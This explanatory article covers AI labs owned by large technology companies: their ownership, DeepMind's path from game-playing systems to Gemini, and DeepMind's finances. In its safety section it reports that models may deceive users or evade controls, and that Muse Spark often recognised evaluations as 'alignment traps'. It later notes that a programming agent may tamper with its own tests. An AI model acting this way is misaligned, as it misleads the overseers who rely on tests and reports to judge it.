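# AI labs inside large technology companies: ownership, control and safety commitments

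## What is an AI lab inside a large technology company?

An AI lab is an organisation that designs and trains artificial intelligence systems. Some labs are separate companies. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the best known. Others are departments of much larger companies that earn most of their money from advertising, online shopping, business software or video games. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, is the oldest and best documented of these. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, also has a lab, as do Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu.

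An in-house lab is an AI research group wholly owned by a larger company whose main income comes from other business. This parent company controls the lab's budget, staff and products. An independent lab is an AI developer that no larger operating company controls. It remains independent even if large companies hold many of its shares, as long as none of them can give it orders.

### What the labs build

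Most of these labs now work on general models, which are single trained systems that handle many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and reading images. Training starts with pretraining, a long and expensive phase in which the system learns patterns from huge amounts of text and images. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and refuse some of them.

Training produces a very long list of numbers, the model weights. Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, announced in October 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them and uses 80 billion at a time, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese report based on one in Business Insider. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Meta let anyone download its earlier models free of charge, run them on their own equipment and modify them, according to Kahn's *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first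 AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (2026), but it kept the weights of Muse Spark, its April 2026 model, to itself. The choice matters for safety because a company that keeps the weights can correct or withdraw a model later, while nobody can recall copies that strangers have downloaded.

A frontier model is a general model at or near the highest level of ability at the time. That level rises every few months, and companies like to say they have reached it. One exception is Peter DeSantis, Amazon's AI chief, who said in June 2026 that the company's models "haven't been at the frontier" and that he hoped to close the gap within a year, according to Stan (2026), *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*. That October, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told employees that MAI-Base-2 outperformed the pretrained model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and had needed a quarter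 of the computing power to train. The comparison was private, Microsoft had an interest in the result, and that generation of OpenAI models was already ageing. A month later, in a sales pitch titled *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), Microsoft AI claimed that its coding model offered 98% of the quality of the newer GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price, so it was not claiming to lead on quality.

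Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people. There is no agreed test for it. When Demis Hassabis and two partners founded DeepMind in 2010, many people considered the idea science fiction. By August 2026 Hassabis was telling staff that AGI felt "close at hand". Amazon named a department after AGI. Meta and Microsoft prefer "superintelligence", which usually means AI well beyond human ability, and use that word in their teams' names.

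### Owning a lab and investing in one

A company's ownership of a lab is easiest to see when the company reorganises. Google DeepMind got a new head in August 2026, announced in a message to staff that Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis made public as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. The new head reports to Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its holding company, Alphabet.

Amazon made harsher changes that summer, and it needed no outsider's consent for them. *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company stopped developing most of its Nova models, including Premier, Omni, Reel and Canvas, to concentrate on one new frontier model. Existing customers can still use the old models, but engineers do little more than keep them running. According to 李, in *算力资源有限，亚马逊砍掉多款自研AI，All in“旗舰大模型”*, Amazon also laid off part of its AGI group, founded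 in 2023, and closed its AGI Lab, which was less than two years old.

Microsoft could not do the same to OpenAI, although it has invested billions of dollars in the company and its stake may be worth more than $100 billion. It sells OpenAI's models to its cloud customers and builds them into its Copilot products. It also has non-public technical information about OpenAI's models, which Suleyman used in the comparison with MAI-Base-2. But when relations between the two companies cooled, Microsoft responded by building its own models, which it would have had less need to do if it controlled OpenAI. Ali Farhadi, who leads Microsoft's Superintelligence team, told Foley (2026) in *Microsoft 2.5* that self-sufficiency was a long-term mission.

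Anthropic is in a similar position with two investors. Amazon and Google have both put billions of dollars into it, rent computing power to it, and compete with it through their own labs. Google has since made another investment of this kind. Jeff Dean, one of its most senior AI researchers, left in August 2026 with a colleague, Sanjay Ghemawat, to start an independent company, and Google is a founding investor in that company and its cloud supplier. An investor that is also a lab's computing supplier and a large customer can put pressure on the lab in many ways, but it still has to negotiate for things that a parent company could order.

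Since 2024 several large companies have used a third arrangement, in which they hire a start-up's leaders and much of its staff and pay to license its technology, without buying the start-up. Microsoft did this with Inflection AI in March 2024, which is how Suleyman, who had co-founded both Inflection and DeepMind, came to run Microsoft AI. Most of Inflection's staff moved to Microsoft, although Inflection remained a separate company with its own shareholders. Britain's competition authority decided that the deal counted as a merger, and then cleared it.

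Amazon's frontier model team has a similar origin. Its leader, Pieter Abbeel, came from the robotics start-up Covariant. Amazon hired Covariant's founders and took a non-exclusive licence, although 李 calls the deal an acquisition. Meta's deal also involved shares. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and made Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, its own chief AI officer. The shares carry no votes, so they give Meta no formal say over Scale, but Wang's new department belongs entirely to Meta. Such deals leave two organisations to classify: the start-up, which may remain legally independent, and the team that left it, which is now in-house.

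### The main in-house labs

| Lab | Owner | Origin | Head | Main model | Owner's main income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google (Alphabet) | DeepMind (2010) and Google Brain (2011), merged in 2023 | Koray Kavukcuoglu | Gemini | Advertising |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta | New unit, 2025 | Alexandr Wang | Muse Wonder | Advertising |
| Microsoft AI | Microsoft | New unit, 2024, with staff from Inflection | Mustafa Suleyman | MAI family | Cloud services and business software |
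| AGI group and frontier model team | Amazon | AGI group founded in 2023, cut back in 2026 | Peter DeSantis; Pieter Abbeel for frontier models | Nova | Retail; cloud computing brings much of the profit |
| Tongyi Lab | Alibaba | Grew out of Alibaba's research academy | Zhou Jingren | Qwen | Online retail |
| Hunyuan team | Tencent | First public model in 2023 | Yao Shunyu | Hunyuan | Games and social networks |
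| Seed | ByteDance | New unit, 2023 | Wu Yonghui | Doubao | Advertising, mainly on its video apps |
| ERNIE teams | Baidu | AI research since 2013 | Wu Tian, for foundation models | ERNIE | Search advertising, historically |

The names of the American lab heads are current as of the second half of 2026, and those of the four Chinese lab heads as of early 2026. These posts change hands often.

Unlike the other American labs, Google DeepMind began partly outside its parent company. One half was DeepMind, a separate company whose founders had their own ideas about what AGI was for before Google bought it in 2014. According to Google DeepMind's website, the other half, Google Brain, started inside Google to find out how AI could improve Google's products. When the two merged, Hassabis told staff in *Announcing Google DeepMind* that the new unit would work faster and "simplify the way we make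 decisions".

Meta, by contrast, built its present lab after its Llama 4 models disappointed in April 2025 and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, was ready to start again with new people. Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, traces the plan to a phone call with Wang that month and a long memo that Wang sent two days later. The lab's first model, Muse Spark, came out a year after Llama 4. Muse Wonder followed in October 2026 and is the first of the lab's models that Meta itself calls frontier-class. Meta presents it as a step towards "personal superintelligence" in its announcement, *Muse Wonder* (2026).

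Amazon's row is the least settled. The AGI group has lost much of its standing, and the frontier model team now gets priority for computing power. That team was preparing a new flagship model for re:Invent, Amazon's yearly cloud conference. Afterwards, Herrera (2026), in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*, judged that Amazon was still determined to do more than supply infrastructure for other people's AI.

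xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, is missing from the table because it is a borderline case. Elon Musk founded it as a separate company. It merged with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, early in 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI in July, as Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported. So it has a parent company, and the remaining question is whether that parent mainly lives on something else.

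Until recently, SpaceXAI fit the definition. In the third quarter of 2026, however, SpaceX's AI segment brought in $7.56 billion of the company's $14.6 billion in revenue, up from $2.56 billion the quarter before, according to Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. Starlink, the satellite internet service that had been the bigger business, and its related services brought in $5.25 billion. AI therefore made up about 52% of revenue, so by that measure SpaceXAI no longer fits the definition.

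But besides training models, the segment builds data centres and rents their computing power to other companies (Boucher, 2026, *SpaceX Q3 2026*), including Anthropic and Google. If we treat that rent as a separate line of business, SpaceXAI may well still be an in-house lab, though a single quarter is weak evidence either way. Whether it counts as in-house makes little difference to questions of control, since SpaceX can direct the lab whatever the source of its revenue.

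### The risks that safety promises address

The safety promises that AI companies have made since 2023 are mostly about harms that could kill many people or do lasting damage to a society, rather than the many everyday problems that AI systems cause, such as wrong answers and leaked private data. The severe harms are usually listed in two groups.

One risk is misuse. A model might give someone the expert help they need to make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. Developers watch for suspicious use and train their models to refuse dangerous requests. They also guard the weights, because a thief could retrain the model until it stops refusing. Meta reported that in one test, Muse Spark refused 98% of the requests that the test's designers thought could help someone develop a bioweapon. That is a good score on a fixed set of questions, but it is weaker evidence of how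 the model would respond to a patient attacker who rewords the request. It also comes from a company that, as Kahn recalls, had admitted to boosting Llama 4's published scores with special versions that ordinary users never got.

The other part is a system that acts against its developers' intentions. Training rewards a model for behaviour that looks right to the person or system scoring it, and the model can pick up habits or aims that nobody meant to teach it. A capable model might then deceive its users or get around the controls on it. Some people inside the companies now worry about this too. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* that Wang, who runs Meta's lab, warned in November 2026 that humanity may lose control of such systems.

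Muse Spark also shows why this second danger is hard to test for. Apollo Research, an outside firm that examines models for deception and similar behaviour, found that Muse Spark recognised test situations more often than any other model the firm had observed, and frequently identified them as "alignment traps". If a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour there may say little about how it will behave afterwards. Meta investigated and found early signs that this awareness affected the model's behaviour in a small share of the tests, but concluded that this was "not a blocking concern for release".

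### Who has the last word

Meta may have been right about that. The effect was small, Muse Spark was not the strongest model on the market, and Meta did publish the finding. Still, Meta investigated the result itself, decided how much it mattered, and stood to gain from the release. It was also under financial pressure, since its previous model had flopped and it had spent billions of dollars on the new team. Wang said on a podcast cited by Witman that Susan Li, the company's finance chief, had taken him aside many times at the end of 2025 to say that "this model has to work".

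At every in-house lab, the people who best understand a model's risks work for a company with other aims, and that company's owners have the last word. A research head may want three more months of testing while the heads of the search, cloud or advertising business want the model now, and the chief executive who settles the matter answers to shareholders. Independent labs also have investors and customers to please, and a rich parent may be better able to afford a delay than a lab that depends on selling its models. But researchers inside a large company can block a release only if the parent has given them that power, and the parent can take it back unless something outside management's control protects it.

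## How did research on games lead to general models?

DeepMind became known for programs that played games. It hardly mattered then who could stop a release, because a Go program could do little harm. The lab's current general models draw partly on that work, but at least as much on separate language research that began at Google as an attempt to improve machine translation.

### Why labs chose games

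A game has a score, so researchers can tell at once whether a change to their program has helped. The program can play millions of games much faster than a person could, and losing harms nobody. A robot that learns by trial and error breaks things, and a program that learned medicine that way would kill patients.

DeepMind also used games because they could generate as much data as it wanted. Hassabis told Digital Trends in 2020 that the company had been a small start-up with little access to data. In the interview book *Architects of Intelligence*, he called games "just our training domain" and said the aim was to find general algorithms for real problems.

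Critics doubted that the methods would transfer because programs can get far more data from playing games than from most real tasks. VentureBeat's *Why games may not be the best benchmark for AI* (2022) gave the example of OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2 that played the equivalent of 180 years of games every day for weeks.

### Learning Atari from the screen

In December 2013, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) described DeepMind's first famous result, a program that learned to play seven games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s games console.

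The program used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error that makes actions leading to reward more likely. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, had reached a superhuman level this way about twenty years earlier, but attempts to repeat its success in chess and Go had gone badly, and many researchers had concluded that backgammon was a special case.

DeepMind's version built on Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989. Q(s, a) is an estimate of the total reward a player can expect after taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible from then on. After each action, the player corrects the estimate:

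new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in the next situation. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience can move the estimate. For example, if the current value is 2, the reward is 1, the discount is 0.9, the best next value is 3 and the learning rate is 0.1, the experience gives a new estimate of 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. This is 1.7 more than the current value. The player moves the value a tenth of the way towards the new estimate, to 2 + 0.1 × 1.7 = 2.17. Over many repetitions, the values of earlier actions come to reflect the later rewards they made possible.

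A simple Q-learning program keeps these values in a table. That was unworkable for Atari, where almost every screen is new, so Mnih and colleagues used a neural network to estimate them. They shrank each screen to a greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels and fed the network the last four images together, enough to determine which way a ball was moving. The network then produced one value for each available action, and each game had between 4 and 18 actions.

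At first the program acted entirely at random. Over the first million frames the researchers lowered the share of random actions to 10%. Otherwise the program took the action with the highest estimated value. It stored each experience (what was on the screen, what it did, what reward it got and what came next) in a memory of the most recent million frames. To learn, it drew 32 stored experiences at random, calculated the target r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) for each, and adjusted the network's weights to bring its estimates closer to those targets.

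The random draw was important because consecutive screens are nearly identical and the player's own habits determine what it sees next. A program that starts to favour moving left soon has little except left-hand scenes to learn from. Replaying old experiences reduces this effect. When DeepMind later switched replay off as a test, performance fell severely, according to Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*.

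The 2013 program beat a human expert at three of the seven games. It averaged 168 points at Breakout, where the expert scored 31, but only 1,705 at Seaquest, where the expert scored 28,010. It did worst at games that required long-term planning. The researchers used the same design and settings for every game except Space Invaders. The program normally used every fourth frame, but the lasers in Space Invaders blinked at a rate that made them invisible at that interval, so it used every third frame instead.

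Google bought DeepMind the following month (Fortune, 2026). By February 2015 the system had played 49 games, and Kumaran and Hassabis reported that it beat earlier machine learning methods at 43 of them. In more than half of the games, it reached over 75% of a professional human tester's level. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball bounced behind the bricks and knocked them out from the back.

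Hassabis later told PC Gamer that the Atari system was "better than any human player" (*You've got basically one AI playing in the mind of another AI*). That was true of some games, but the system fell far short of it on others. It was also general only in a limited sense, because DeepMind could reuse the method for each new game but had to train a new network every time.

### AlphaGo

Go was harder for computers than chess. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves and a game lasts about 80 moves, while the figures for Go are about 250 and 150. Since the 1950s, game programs had combined a search through possible moves with a formula for scoring positions, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion that way in 1997. For Go, nobody could write a good enough formula. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, recounts that researchers made progress from 2006 with Monte Carlo tree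 search, which explores only a sample of the possible moves, but that programs then stalled at the level of a strong amateur.

DeepMind's answer was to let neural networks guide the search. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained AlphaGo in stages:

1. They trained a policy network to predict the next move of strong human players, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. It was right 57% of the time, against 44% for the best earlier program.
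2. They had a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself. The only reward came at the end, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and training made every move of a winning game a little more likely. The copy came to win more than 80% of its games against the original.
3. They trained a value network to look at a position and predict the winner. When they used whole human games for this, the network memorised the results, because positions from one game are so alike. They got round the problem by generating 30 million new games and taking one position from each.

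During a match, AlphaGo explored thousands of possible continuations. At each point it followed the move with the highest sum of its average result so far and a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the probability that the policy network gave the move and N is how often the search had already tried it. The search therefore tried moves with a high P early, and relied more on their average results as N grew. At the end of each line, the program averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game. It then played the move it had explored most often.

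The search worked better with the network that imitated people than with the stronger network from stage two. Silver and colleagues thought this was because people consider a wider range of moves.

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs, and in October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. In Seoul in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1. According to Plaat, experts had thought such a result was at least ten years away. In the second game, AlphaGo's 37th move looked so strange that professional commentators first took it for a mistake. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place.

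### AlphaZero, MuZero and AlphaStar

DeepMind then removed human input from its systems step by step. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and was given only the rules (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

AlphaZero uses a single network, which starts with random weights, to suggest moves and predict the game's result. In each position, a tree search looks ahead and usually finds better moves than the network suggested. Training then adjusts the network so that its suggestions are closer to the moves the search selected and its predictions are closer to the actual results. The improved network makes the next search better, and training continues this way for 700,000 steps.

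AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training on a very large amount of hardware, including 5,000 of Google's own AI chips to generate the games. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Stockfish had to play at a fixed minute per move with one gigabyte of memory for stored positions, which some chess programmers considered unfair, so the exact margin matters less than how quickly AlphaZero learned. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It still needed a separately trained copy for each type of game.

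AlphaZero's search also relied on the game's rules to determine what position would follow each move. A robot or a business assistant has no equivalent set of rules. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, learned its own substitute for the rules. One part of it turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, a second part predicts how those numbers will change after an action and what reward will follow, and a third suggests moves and estimates the eventual result. The numbers only have to be useful for predicting rewards, results and sensible moves, even if they don't describe the board accurately.

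MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and beat the best previous system in 42 of 57 Atari games. More search kept improving its play in Go, but in Atari the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations per move, perhaps because the learned model's predictions were less accurate there. The method did not cover games such as poker, in which players cannot see everything. According to Google DeepMind, Google also used MuZero outside games, to compress YouTube videos.

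StarCraft II is a real-time video game of war and economics that hides most of the map from each player. DeepMind first trained its program, AlphaStar, on human games, hundreds of thousands of which the game's publisher had released. It then set up a league of programs with different strategies and kept training them against one another. A program that practises only against its current self can lose the ability to beat strategies it has not faced recently, so the league kept many strategies in play. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reported that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. A preliminary version had challenged two top professionals in January 2019, but the later result was more convincing because, as Google DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explained, the later version played the full game under conditions that professionals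 had approved.

### Games at other companies

Other parent companies paid for similar research. Facebook, as Meta was then called, worked with Carnegie Mellon University on Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. Pluribus developed a general strategy by playing against copies of itself and refined it by search during each hand. In the same year, Microsoft's researchers in Asia brought their mahjong program, Suphx, to tenth dan on the Japanese site Tenhou, a rank very few people have ever reached there. Microsoft, which owns Minecraft, also gave AI agents tasks in the game such as chopping trees and avoiding lava, hoping that some of the lessons would one day help household robots, WHYY reported.

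Meta's Cicero (2022) was closer to the general models that followed. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. One part of Cicero planned moves and predicted what the other players would do, and a language model wrote messages that fitted the plan. In 40 online games, it scored more than double the human average. Cicero showed that search and reinforcement learning could work alongside a language model, but the language model had come from outside games research.

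### The transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), a paper from Google Brain, introduced a new kind of neural network, the transformer, and tested it mainly on translation. The leading translation systems of the time were recurrent networks, which had to finish processing one word before starting the next. This made them slow to train, and they tended to lose track of connections between distant words.

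A transformer handles all the words of a training text at once. For each word, it calculates a query (roughly, what this word needs to know), a key (what the word has to offer others) and a value (the information itself). It compares the query of each word with the keys of the other words, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. In symbols,

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

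where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key and softmax is the function that makes the weights add up to 1. A pronoun can thus draw directly on the noun it refers to, however far back that noun is. Because these calculations can run side by side, the design suits modern chips very well. The larger of the two models that Vaswani and colleagues trained set a new record for a single model in English-to-French translation after three and a half days on eight graphics processors.

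The transformer turned out to be useful for much more than translation. A large language model is a transformer that has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in enormous amounts of text. The text itself contains the right answer at every step, so nobody has to invent a score. To predict well, the model has to learn grammar, facts and some reasoning. The internet already held enough data for language, although critics of the research on games had complained that the real world offers too little.

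Google Brain built its own series of such models, including BERT, LaMDA and PaLM. But Google had published the design, so OpenAI could use it too, and OpenAI's ChatGPT forced Google to hurry. DeepMind also had its own language models by 2021, and its researchers worked out how much text a model of a given size should learn from. When describing the 2023 merger, Hassabis credited the two teams with laying foundations "from Deep Reinforcement Learning to Transformers". He was right about where each idea took off, but the teams' work overlapped more than that suggests.

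### One network for many tasks

Gato was DeepMind's most direct attempt before the merger to combine the two lines of research. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with 1.2 billion weights on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, holding conversations, captioning photographs and stacking blocks with a real robot arm.

The researchers converted all the data into tokens. They split text into pieces from a list of 32,000, cut images into small squares, wrote each button press as a whole number, and sorted the movements of robot joints into 1,024 bins. Controlling a robot then became the same kind of problem as finishing a sentence, because in both cases the network predicted the next token from the ones before it. A short example at the start of a session showed the network which task to perform.

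Gato used the same weights for every task, which was new for DeepMind's game-playing systems. It got over half of an expert's score on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. Most of the experts were programs that DeepMind had trained by reinforcement learning on one task each, and Gato had learned by imitating recordings of them. The specialists still played Atari games better than Gato did. Gato showed that one network could hold many skills, but left open whether those skills would improve one another.

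Gemini, the first large model of the merged lab, came out in December 2023. *Gemini* (Gemini Team, 2023) listed Gato among earlier work on images, but Gemini 1.0 descended mostly from the language models. Google trained this transformer from the start on text, images, audio and video together. The largest version, Gemini Ultra, scored 90.04% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with the 89.8% that the benchmark's creators had estimated for human experts. For that score, the team had the model work through each question many times and took the answer on which enough attempts agreed.

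The team acknowledged that such scores can be fragile. On HellaSwag, another popular test, a little extra training on particular web pages raised Gemini Ultra's score to 96%, an increase that reflects those pages more than the model's ability.

The influence of research on games was clearer in AlphaCode 2, a programming system built on Gemini that combined the model's reasoning with search. It did better than about 85% of entrants in online programming contests, whereas its predecessor had reached the middle of the field.

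### What carried over and what did not

Reinforcement learning has since become central to how labs train general models. To improve a model's reasoning, a lab gives it a mathematics or programming problem whose answer a computer can check, lets it write out many attempts and rewards the successful ones. This is close to the second stage of AlphaGo's training, with a written solution in place of a game. Labs use much the same method to train agents, which are models that carry out whole tasks on a computer. Researchers argue in NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* that programming suits the method so well because it resembles a game with clear rules and immediate feedback. They also argue that AI systems do much worse in games they have never seen, which suggests that the skill depends heavily on familiar material.

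Search methods from the games research also remained in use, most visibly in mathematics. AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning and search methods, and together with a geometry program it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2025 a version of Gemini called Deep Think reached gold-medal standard. Hassabis said that Deep Think used an approach inspired by AlphaGo and that the latest Gemini models use some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, but he did not specify which.

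Hassabis's account somewhat favors his own lab's work. He also presents AlphaFold, the protein-structure program that earned its leaders a Nobel Prize in 2024, as a product of AlphaGo's success. AlphaGo may well have given the team its confidence, but AlphaFold learned from protein structures that scientists had already worked out and did not need self-play or tree search.

General models could not learn without human examples, as AlphaZero did. AlphaZero could start with random moves because even random games produce wins and losses. A language model that started with random letters would never produce a correct proof, so there would be nothing to reward. General models need to learn from human writing first, and they learn much of what it contains, including instructions for doing harm.

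Most uses of general models also lack a clear score. No rule defines a helpful answer or a fair summary, so people or other models have to judge, and a system that learns from their judgements can learn to please the judge. Even exact scores can mislead. In 2013, Mnih and colleagues mentioned an earlier Atari method that had found and exploited design flaws in several games. This was only a curiosity in games, but a programming agent that tampers with its own tests is doing the same thing, and somebody may rely on the result.

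DeepMind has meanwhile returned to games with a different aim. "The real world doesn't come with scores and rule books," wrote Moufarek and Bolton (2026) in *From Atari to EVE Online*. DeepMind's SIMA 2, an agent built on Gemini, plays games such as No Man's Sky and Valheim by looking at the screen, following conversational instructions and using an ordinary keyboard and mouse. DeepMind's Genie 3 model generates worlds for people and agents to explore, which gives the lab practice environments that no game studio has to build.

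DeepMind's newest project uses EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of players have run and fought over a shared economy for more than twenty years. DeepMind wants to study agents that remember, plan over months and keep learning. It is starting with an offline copy, separate from live players, and says it would consider the live game only once the technology is mature. Agents can now do harm elsewhere, but in the offline copy they can fail without harming anyone, as they could in earlier games research.

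### From one use to many

AlphaGo had little commercial value, its stolen weights would have been of little use except for playing Go, and DeepMind could have held it back for another year without affecting Google's sales. Gemini, which reached its fourth generation in autumn 2026, differs in all three respects. The first version came in one form for Google's chatbot and another for outside developers, who could build it into products that Google had never thought of. General models tend to improve at many things at once, and their developers cannot test every use in advance. They also cannot simply remove the dangerous skills, because these are often the same skills that customers pay for. For example, a model's ability to find security flaws can help intruders as well as the programmers who have to fix them.

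## What does the parent give the lab, and what does it want back?

AlphaGo made DeepMind famous but earned almost nothing, and for years the lab depended on its owner for money. Google paid £400 million for DeepMind in 2014, according to BusinessLive's *Google’s DeepMind swallows £1.1bn in funding as losses mount* (2020). Some of the lab's finances since then are public because DeepMind Technologies Limited, a British company, must file yearly accounts at Companies House, the public register of businesses. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon publish no separate accounts for their labs.

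### Early losses and later profits

DeepMind lost £302.2 million in 2017. In 2018 it lost £470.2 million on revenue of £102.8 million and owed another £1.04 billion due within a year, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million*. In 2019 it lost £476.6 million. Most of the money went on staff. The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* put staff and related costs for 2019 at £468 million, when the lab had about 1,000 employees.

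A start-up in that position would have had to find new investors. DeepMind owed the money to another part of Google, which waived the £1.1 billion loan and its interest in 2019 (Thomson, 2020, *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount*). DeepMind's 2024 accounts still list a capital contribution of £1,114.8 million from its owner, which is almost certainly the old loan.

DeepMind made its first profit, £43.8 million, in 2020. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* reported that the company sold only to other Google companies and gave no specific reason for its jump in revenue. Revenue was £265.5 million in 2019. By 2021 it was £1,265 million, according to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023), with a profit of £102 million that year and £61 million in 2022. In 2023 DeepMind paid its parent a dividend of £175 million.

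### How DeepMind made a profit in 2024

The figures for 2024 come from DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for that year.

| £ million | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,526.9 | 1,325.4 |
| Administration expenses | −1,390.6 | −1,114.3 |
| Other operating income | 0 | 6.1 |
| Operating profit | 136.2 | 217.2 |
| Net interest received | 12.2 | 13.6 |
| Tax | −35.5 | −57.0 |
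| Profit for the year | 112.9 | 173.9 |

The revenue consisted of fees that other Alphabet companies paid DeepMind for research and development. Most of the costs also came from inside the group. DeepMind has no employees of its own. Other Alphabet companies employ its researchers and charge it for them, and in 2024 these staff and related charges were £1,011.9 million.

The fee includes a margin over DeepMind's costs. DeepMind's revenue exceeded its administration expenses by about 10% in 2023 and about 19% in 2024. As a result, its profit rose by 54% in 2024 even though its revenue fell by 13%. Large groups consider tax when they set such margins, because tax authorities expect a company to charge its sister companies roughly what it would charge an unrelated one.

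If the margin for 2024 had been 5%, revenue would have been 1,114.3 × 1.05, or about £1,170 million, and operating profit would have been about £62 million instead of £217 million, with no change in the research or in the quality of Gemini. DeepMind's profit is therefore no evidence that its models make money, because no outside customer agreed to the price. The losses before 2020 didn't mean the research was worthless either, since Alphabet could have removed them at any time by paying a higher fee.

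The accounts also cover only part of the lab. The directors say the 2023 merger with Google Brain did not affect the British company's operations, so the costs of the wider Google DeepMind appear elsewhere in Alphabet's accounts. The computers that train Gemini belong to other parts of the group. At the end of 2024 the British company's only tangible assets were furniture and fixtures with a book value of £176,000.

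Google has promised in writing to support DeepMind for at least twelve months after DeepMind's directors approved its accounts in July 2025. The directors relied on that promise when they judged that DeepMind could keep operating. The promise protects DeepMind's creditors, but it gives the researchers no claim to a budget beyond that year.

### Computing power and people

DeepMind's early years cost little compared with what its parent now spends on computing. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's capital spending (money for long-lasting assets such as data centres and chips) was $51.4 billion. That is about $560 million a day, roughly DeepMind's entire loss for 2018.

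The other large parent companies spend on a similar scale. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected their forecasts for the year:

| Company | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
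| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

Together they expected to spend $720–740 billion. This total is not the labs' budget, because most of Amazon's money goes to its cloud business, and Google and Microsoft also build data centres for cloud customers, some of whom are rival AI developers. But a lab inside one of these companies can use computing power that an independent lab has to rent, often from the same companies.

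Meta's figure may leave out part of what it will pay for data centres in Louisiana and Texas. It owns 20% of these projects, which should cost $41 billion, and will later pay rent on the finished buildings.

The parents are now straining their finances to pay for this. In the third quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta all had capital spending that exceeded the cash their businesses brought in (negative free cash flow). Google's shortfall was $9.1 billion, though a European fine and stocks of chips for sale added to it. Google has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases, nearly two years of Alphabet's revenue at the current rate.

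Hiring has become expensive too. Meta paid $14.3 billion for its stake in Scale AI, about twenty times what Google had paid for all of DeepMind eleven years earlier. Meta then offered researchers at other labs pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars including shares, according to Kahn. Even so, the Scale deal cost only about a tenth of Meta's expected capital spending for 2026.

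### What the money is for

Alphabet's third-quarter results show what a parent hopes to get for such sums. Google Search grew by 12% to $63.4 billion, about half of Alphabet's revenue. Google Cloud grew by 103% to $30.71 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026). Google DeepMind's models write the AI answers in Search, and cloud customers rent them. The models also run the Gemini app, which had over 950 million monthly users by August 2026, according to Pichai and Hassabis.

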